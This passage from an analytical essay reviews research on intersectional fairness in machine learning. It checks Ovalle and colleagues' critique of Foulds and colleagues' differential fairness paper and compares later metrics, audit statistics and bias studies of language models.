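The feminicide project shows that researchers can work in the way the review recommends, at least where nobody with power over the system stands to lose. It was a favourable case, because the activists and the researchers wanted the same thing and the activists were also the users. A bank owns its lending model, and its interests conflict with those of the people it refuses loans. Co-design there would require the bank to give up some control, and the feminicide project offers no evidence about how to bring that about.

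### Checking the charge against Foulds and colleagues

Ovalle and colleagues use *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* as an example more than once. They say that it discusses power only in its abstract and that it mentions intersectionality without citing any relevant literature, though the second claim conflicts with their own table.

The paper exists in several versions, which might have explained the contradiction. James Foulds and Shimei Pan wrote the first in 2018. A longer version followed in 2019, and a four-page version with four authors appeared at ICDE, a database conference, in 2020. The review's reference list gives the first version's two authors and year with the conference paper's page numbers.

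The conference version does not support the claim. In its four pages, Foulds and colleagues cite Crenshaw, Collins, the Combahee River Collective, bell hooks, Audre Lorde and an 1851 speech by Sojourner Truth. They also thank Rosie Kar for advice on intersectional feminism. The longer versions cite Crenshaw and Collins too.

The annotators' claim that the word "power" appears only in the abstract is true of the long 2019 version. That is probably the version they read, because only it contains both passages that the review quotes. The first, a sentence from the abstract about "interlocking systems of power and oppression", is missing from the conference abstract, and the body of the conference paper never uses the word "power". The second, a sentence introducing the 80% rule, is in the conference version but not in the 2018 one.

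To support its claim about citations, the review reports that 19% of the papers using the word "intersectionality" cite none of the literature. By its table, that is 5 of 26 papers, and Foulds and Pan's is not one of them. Elsewhere, the review cites Foulds and Pan's work as an example of papers that discuss power and inequality "in depth at first" and then reduce intersectionality to subgroup fairness. That description cannot be true of a paper that mentions power only in its abstract.

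Searching for the word is also a poor way to test whether a paper engages with power. The review counts Kirk and colleagues among those who do, while noting that they do not use the term. By the same standard, Foulds and colleagues qualify, since they discuss systems of oppression at some length and name the school-to-prison pipeline and the prison-industrial complex.

That discussion also affects how they design their metric. Because they trace many group differences in "merit" or "risk" to unfair social processes, they argue against the principle of infra-marginality, which holds that a fairness test should take such differences into account. In police searches, the risk would be the probability that a person is carrying contraband. If people's potential would be about the same across groups without those processes, they reason, similar outcomes across groups and subgroups are usually the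 right aim. They therefore require a fairness definition to correct systematic differences caused by structural oppression rather than codify them.

The review's most accurate complaint is that some papers discuss inequality in depth and then drop the subject. Foulds and colleagues, for example, use intersectionality to justify parity. Their argument depends mostly on an assumption about equal potential, which they state openly. But once they have the formula, they test it on recidivism data without asking whether courts should be predicting recidivism at all.

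### Whether silence about power rules out a method

If a paper on a fairness metric didn't discuss power, that would be evidence about the paper, and perhaps about what its authors considered worth writing, but other people could still use the metric for purposes the authors never discussed. Foulds and Pan suggested in 2018 that scholars and activists could use their metric to criticize deployed systems, and even social processes that involve no algorithm, such as stop-and-frisk policing. A campaigner who measures a large disparity in police stops can add her own analysis of power.

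The examples in the review show no simple link between a paper's use of intersectionality theory and its substance. The review's table marks Buolamwini and Gebru's study as citing no intersectionality literature, yet the review praises the study for recognising that police who use facial recognition target Black communities at a higher rate. The abstract of Foulds and colleagues' Bayesian paper names interlocking systems of power and oppression, but the researchers still chose the benchmark the review objects to most strongly.

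Silence can still have a cost, which is visible in the training method that accompanies differential fairness. Foulds and colleagues train a model to make few errors while also paying a penalty for unfairness:

$$R=\max(0,\;\epsilon-\epsilon_1)$$

Here ε is the model's measured disparity and ε₁ is the level the developer is willing to accept. Setting ε₁ to zero penalizes every disparity between subgroups, while setting it to the disparity already in the data penalizes the model only for increasing that disparity.

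The two settings can produce very different penalties. In the census case study of 2018, one model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year without using their race, gender or nationality. Its ε was 2.14, meaning that some prediction was about 8.5 times as likely for one subgroup as for another. The penalty would be 2.14 with ε₁ at zero, but only 0.074 with ε₁ at the level of the test data, which had an ε of 2.06. Setting ε₁ to zero therefore pushes the model to counteract inequality in American incomes, while setting it to the level of the data leaves nearly all of that inequality unpenalised.

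Foulds and Pan wrote that the choice between accommodating group differences and counteracting them may involve a political judgement. The equation doesn't determine which to choose, so the same code can serve either aim. The argument about oppression gives developers a reason to consider setting the value to zero, but a developer who has seen only the equation may choose whichever value reduces accuracy least, without noticing the political choice.

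## How later research answers, repeats or ignores the criticism

Critics of AI fairness agree that the field uses intersectionality superficially, but they disagree about which papers do better. Ovalle and colleagues presented the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues as a good example of statistical work. Two years later, Turcios and colleagues judged the same paper inconsistent with all five of their guidelines. Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers may learn about Black women from data on other people.

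### Borrowing data from other groups

Ovalle and colleagues criticized Foulds and colleagues' Bayesian model for borrowing data without stating the social assumptions involved. Wang and colleagues suggest similar borrowing when training models, but only after checking that it suits the task.

They used California census records from 2018. For each of three prediction tasks, they trained a model on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random Black woman who has the outcome above a random Black woman who doesn't, so random guessing would score about 50.

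| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

The margins of error are one or two points. For income, the choice of training group made no real difference. For the other two tasks, training on Black women worked best, so a shortage of them in the data could do harm. Wang and colleagues then found the mixture of Black men and white women that produced the best model for Black women, and gradually replaced some of the people in that training data with Black women. The replacements barely helped on health coverage, so using data from the other two groups looks acceptable there. They did help on travel time, which suggests a pattern that is missing from the other two groups' data.

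Borrowing still requires data on Black women, since the researchers used a separate sample of them to choose the mixture. A developer with very few Black women in the data could easily choose a bad mixture.

Wang and colleagues add that relying too much on borrowed data would defeat the purpose of intersectionality, and that "mathematical structure in no way implies societal structure". They state and test their statistical assumption, which partly meets Ovalle and colleagues' request. But they explicitly take no view on social causes, so they don't explain how racism and sexism combine to affect, for example, commuting. Ovalle and colleagues wanted papers to state assumptions of that kind. On this point, the paper they praised and the one they faulted differ only in degree.

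### Why the critics reached different verdicts

Turcios and colleagues object to borrowing from other groups at all. Their first guideline requires researchers to treat social identities as shaping one another, and on that view nobody can work out a Black woman's situation by combining those of white women and Black men. This is a good objection to reading the scores as evidence about people's lives, but a weaker one to the claim that a model can predict health coverage about as well after learning from other groups, because Wang and colleagues tested that claim directly.

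Turcios and colleagues also object to the treatment of people who ticked "Other" for race. Wang and colleagues compared keeping these people as a group, leaving them out of the training data, and giving each the racial label of the person with the most similar record. Turcios and colleagues describe the relabelling as a proposal and say it compromises people's identities. But Wang and colleagues were testing it as one of three options. No option performed best on every dataset, and Wang and colleagues advised "extreme caution" about any recategorisation.

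*Critical Tools for Machine Learning* (2022), by Goda Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor, did better, with misalignment on two guidelines and partial alignment on three. The researchers did not present an algorithm but ran workshops on designing machine-learning systems with concepts from critical theory, such as situated knowledge, the idea that people always know things from a particular position. Turcios and colleagues credit the researchers with getting participants to think about users unlike themselves, but fault them for discussing intersectionality only in the introduction and for leaving the role of social power in the workshops unclear.

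Wang and colleagues failed five guidelines and Klumbytė and colleagues failed two, but their results on the underlying criteria were closer. The five guidelines contain 17 criteria. Going by the written findings, Wang and colleagues partly met seven. Klumbytė and colleagues also partly met seven and fully met one, while three did not apply. Turcios and colleagues give no rule for combining criteria into a verdict. On the first guideline, Wang and colleagues partly met two of the three criteria and failed, while Klumbytė and colleagues partly met one and received partial credit. Klumbytė and colleagues also received partial credit for their statistical methods, although they had none to assess.

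The two sets of critics also assessed different things. Ovalle and colleagues mostly asked whether authors discuss the theory's concerns, which a quantitative paper can do in prose. Turcios and colleagues asked whether the method itself respects the theory, and one of their criteria is that researchers avoid rigidly fitting people into equations. It is hard to see how any fairness metric could meet that criterion. A researcher who wants to follow the critics therefore gets conflicting advice, either to explain the assumptions behind borrowed data or not to borrow it.

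### Small groups and the burden of proof

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) treat the difficulty as statistical in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They grant that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than measuring models, but they focus on how an auditor can verify that a model is fair to groups with very few members.

They imagine a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, not counting age. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four per subgroup. In a subgroup of one person, the model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

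Like Foulds and colleagues, Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting disparities by group size, as Kearns and colleagues do, lowers the standard for minorities. If the rule allows a weighted disparity of up to 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because a model that is wrong about every member and right about everyone else would still pass.

The weighting can also make a model fail simply because the auditor collected more data. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the score is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the auditor finds more members of the group and its share rises to 5%, the score rises above 0.03 and the same model fails (own calculation, adapted from an example by Himmelreich and colleagues). Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by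 training models on growing samples of small groups. The score rose in two of the four datasets they report in detail and followed a less consistent pattern in the other two.

They propose dropping equality as the goal and asking whether the model is accurate enough for every group. For a group *G* with *n* members and measured accuracy *m*, they calculate

$$m(G)\;\pm\;1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)\,\bigl(1-m(G)\bigr)}{n_G}}$$

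The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if some group's upper bound falls below the required accuracy. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if every group's lower bound is above the requirement. Here are the bounds for two groups with the same measured accuracy of 70% (own calculation):

| Group size | Lower bound (pessimist) | Upper bound (optimist) |
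|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the requirement is 80%, the optimist rejects the model based on the large group's results but not the small group's. If it is 65%, the pessimist accepts the model for the large group only. To pass for the small group, the model would have to be right about 16 of the 20 people instead of 14. Choosing between the two tests means deciding whether missing data should count against the group or the developer. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test could encourage developers to avoid gathering evidence, though in their experiments on 18 datasets its score tended to rise with more data.

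The formula is least reliable for the groups that motivated it. If a model is right about all three members of a group, the margin of error is zero and the pessimist's test certifies perfect accuracy. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the model exactly met the requirement for all 2,592 subgroups, the optimist's test would still flag about 130 of them by chance. The researchers mention a standard correction for multiple tests but leave overlapping groups aside. A standard of "accurate enough" also permits large gaps between groups, since a model that is 99% accurate for white men and 80% accurate for Black women passes if the threshold is 80%.

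### Testing for an effect of the combination

A small sample makes it hard to know how a subgroup fares, and finding out why is a further problem. Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson addressed that further problem in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (2016). Social scientists had complained that intersectionality theory yields few testable predictions. The three philosophers replied that some of its characteristic claims are causal, and that researchers can draw them as causal graphs and test them against data. One such claim is that being both Black and a woman has an effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects of race and gender.

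At AIES in 2025, Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether existing metrics can pick out such an effect. They cite the 2023 review among work that recognises discrimination on several grounds. Writing *P* for each group's approval rate, they measure the interaction as

$$\Delta=P_{\text{Black women}}-P_{\text{white women}}-P_{\text{Black men}}+P_{\text{white men}}$$

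If race and gender each subtract a fixed amount from a person's chances, Δ is zero, and the researchers call this multiple discrimination. They call a case "intersectional" only if Δ is not zero and neither race nor gender makes a difference on its own.

Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions, with different kinds of bias built in, and applied four metrics to them. The scores were higher for multiple discrimination than for intersectional discrimination, and highest when both were present. They conclude that the metrics often fail to detect intersectional discrimination. But in another experiment, every metric rose steadily as they strengthened the interaction alone. The results show that the metrics detect both kinds of bias but do not distinguish between them. The ranking also depends on the strength of each bias, and the strengths were not equal.

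Their intersectional dataset doesn't seem to fit their own definition either. Its built-in bias affects only Black women, but this also shifts the average for all women and for all Black people. If the groups were equal in size and 20% of Black women got loans, compared with 60% of every other group, the rate would be 40% for women and 60% for men. The imaginary lender who approves only Black men and white women does fit the definition, and subgroup metrics immediately reveal the bias. The definition is also narrower than Crenshaw's account, which includes the separate forms of discrimination.

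Even the size of Δ depends on the scale. Suppose the approval rates are 80% for white men, 40% for white women and for Black men, and 20% for Black women. Being Black halves a person's chances, and so does being a woman. There is no interaction when the rates are compared as ratios, but Δ, which compares differences, is 20 percentage points. Anyone running a causal test therefore needs to argue first for how the disadvantages would combine if they were independent. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods as the next step, which is close to what Bright and his co-authors offered nine years earlier.

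### Subgroup metrics in 2026

Researchers continue to apply the older metrics to newer systems. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 8,112 multiple-choice questions about people who differ in race and also in gender or social class. In one question, a Black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to pick who was trying to buy drugs. One version of the question doesn't give enough information to tell, and the other identifies the woman.

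The researchers scored the answers with the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues and with differential fairness. The weighted score never rose above 0.03, which looks excellent, but with many subgroups, each has a small share of the questions, and this keeps the score low however large the gap. Differential fairness was infinite in 13 of 24 results because some subgroup never received the favourable answer. This happened because, when the facts were missing, most models nearly always correctly replied that nobody could know, which left few other answers to compare.

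Accuracy was more informative. When the text made the answer clear, all six models were 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate on questions about race and class if the right answer matched a stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse for race and gender in five models. That result needs checking because, for all six models, the accuracy figures in their table for answers that contradict a stereotype are identical to the bias scores, which suggests a copying error.

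Boufaied and colleagues say that they measure something narrower than Crenshaw's concept, but Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) don't draw that distinction in *MIFair*. They recognise that discrimination often arises from combinations of attributes, and treat intersectionality as a setting with several attributes at once. Their method trains a model with a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the model's prediction and is zero when the two are independent. In a test where the model had to identify hair colour in photographs, the strongest penalty removed 96% of this dependence and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1%.

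Monnier and colleagues repeat several habits that Ovalle and colleagues criticised. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers for the importance of intersectionality, but cite neither Crenshaw nor Collins. In their main experiments on census data, they code race as "White" or "Non-White", so an auditor could not see a disparity specific to Black women, the group Crenshaw began with. They also report weaker results for non-white subgroups under one fairness definition, because the data contained too few positive examples.

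Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, address the large number of subgroups. Their program trains a model, finds the subgroup it treats worst, adds a rule protecting that subgroup, and trains again until no subgroup exceeds the limit. Often fewer than ten such rules are enough, though there can be thousands of possible subgroups. However, they use the size-weighted measure, so the smallest groups get the least protection. They concede that neglecting small groups makes the approach inadequate for intersectional bias, but see merit in checking every group that has enough data. That is reasonable as long as the people who use the result know which groups were not checked.

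### Whether one method suits every group

In all these methods, the attribute can be any characteristic. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers should have to justify applying a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another. She describes a stereotype benchmark whose makers applied every stereotype to every group they had listed, so that "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" counts as a stereotype although the usual one is the opposite. Another benchmark tests for age discrimination by comparing people over 60 with younger people, although the main US law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over.

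Wang doesn't want a separate method for every case. The same measure of wage gaps, for instance, may work whoever is underpaid, and extending it to disabled people could draw attention to a neglected group. She also thinks context limits the number of subgroups. Crenshaw needed to consider only Black and white men and women to make her case, and Wang argues that endlessly splitting groups, which worried Kong, is a serious problem only in the abstract. Someone still has to choose the context, and may choose badly, but can at least give reasons that others can dispute.

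In an earlier paper, Wang and colleagues offered a partial remedy for metrics that ignore which group is which. They trained models to predict income and compared how often the models correctly identified each subgroup's high earners. The best of five fairness algorithms cut the largest gap between subgroups from 13.9 percentage points to 2.8. Yet the subgroup with the fewest high earners in the data still ranked third out of four on average, and the one with the most ranked near the top. They therefore proposed reporting how closely the model's ranking of groups follows the ranking already in the data. Unlike the largest gap, this measure reveals an existing hierarchy, but it doesn't show how the hierarchy arose.

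### What Chang and Ovalle did next

Chang's later work on bias still compares subgroups, but with more attention to what the comparison means. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), Yixin Wan and Chang studied language agency, which is whether a text describes people as leaders and achievers or as warm and helpful. They had three language models (ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral) write biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, and compared the results by gender, race and both together. The models' text showed more gender bias than human writing did, and the bias was largest for the combined groups. Part of that last difference is expected, because averaging over a whole gender or race hides the extremes within it.

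Telling the models to avoid bias was unreliable and often made the bias worse. Wan and Chang instead used a classifier to find the sentences that stressed warmth and had the model rewrite only those. The study follows the review's advice to look beyond a single attribute, and it measures a harm specific to race and gender. Its remedy is closer to what the review criticised, because it adjusts the text so that more people sound like leaders without addressing why employers and universities value leading over helping.

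Ovalle and co-authors came closer to the review's programme in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024). They studied bias against transgender and nonbinary people, whom the usual tests for language models mostly overlook because those tests compare men with women. The study covered 12 models at successive stages of alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless by teaching it which answers people prefer. They found that alignment can amplify the original model's stigmatising language and its failures to respect a person's gender.

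They traced the harm through the stages of development instead of testing only the finished product, and recommended evaluations informed by the communities concerned. Both steps follow the review. But the study focuses on gender, so it can't show whether the harm differs for, say, Black and white transgender people.
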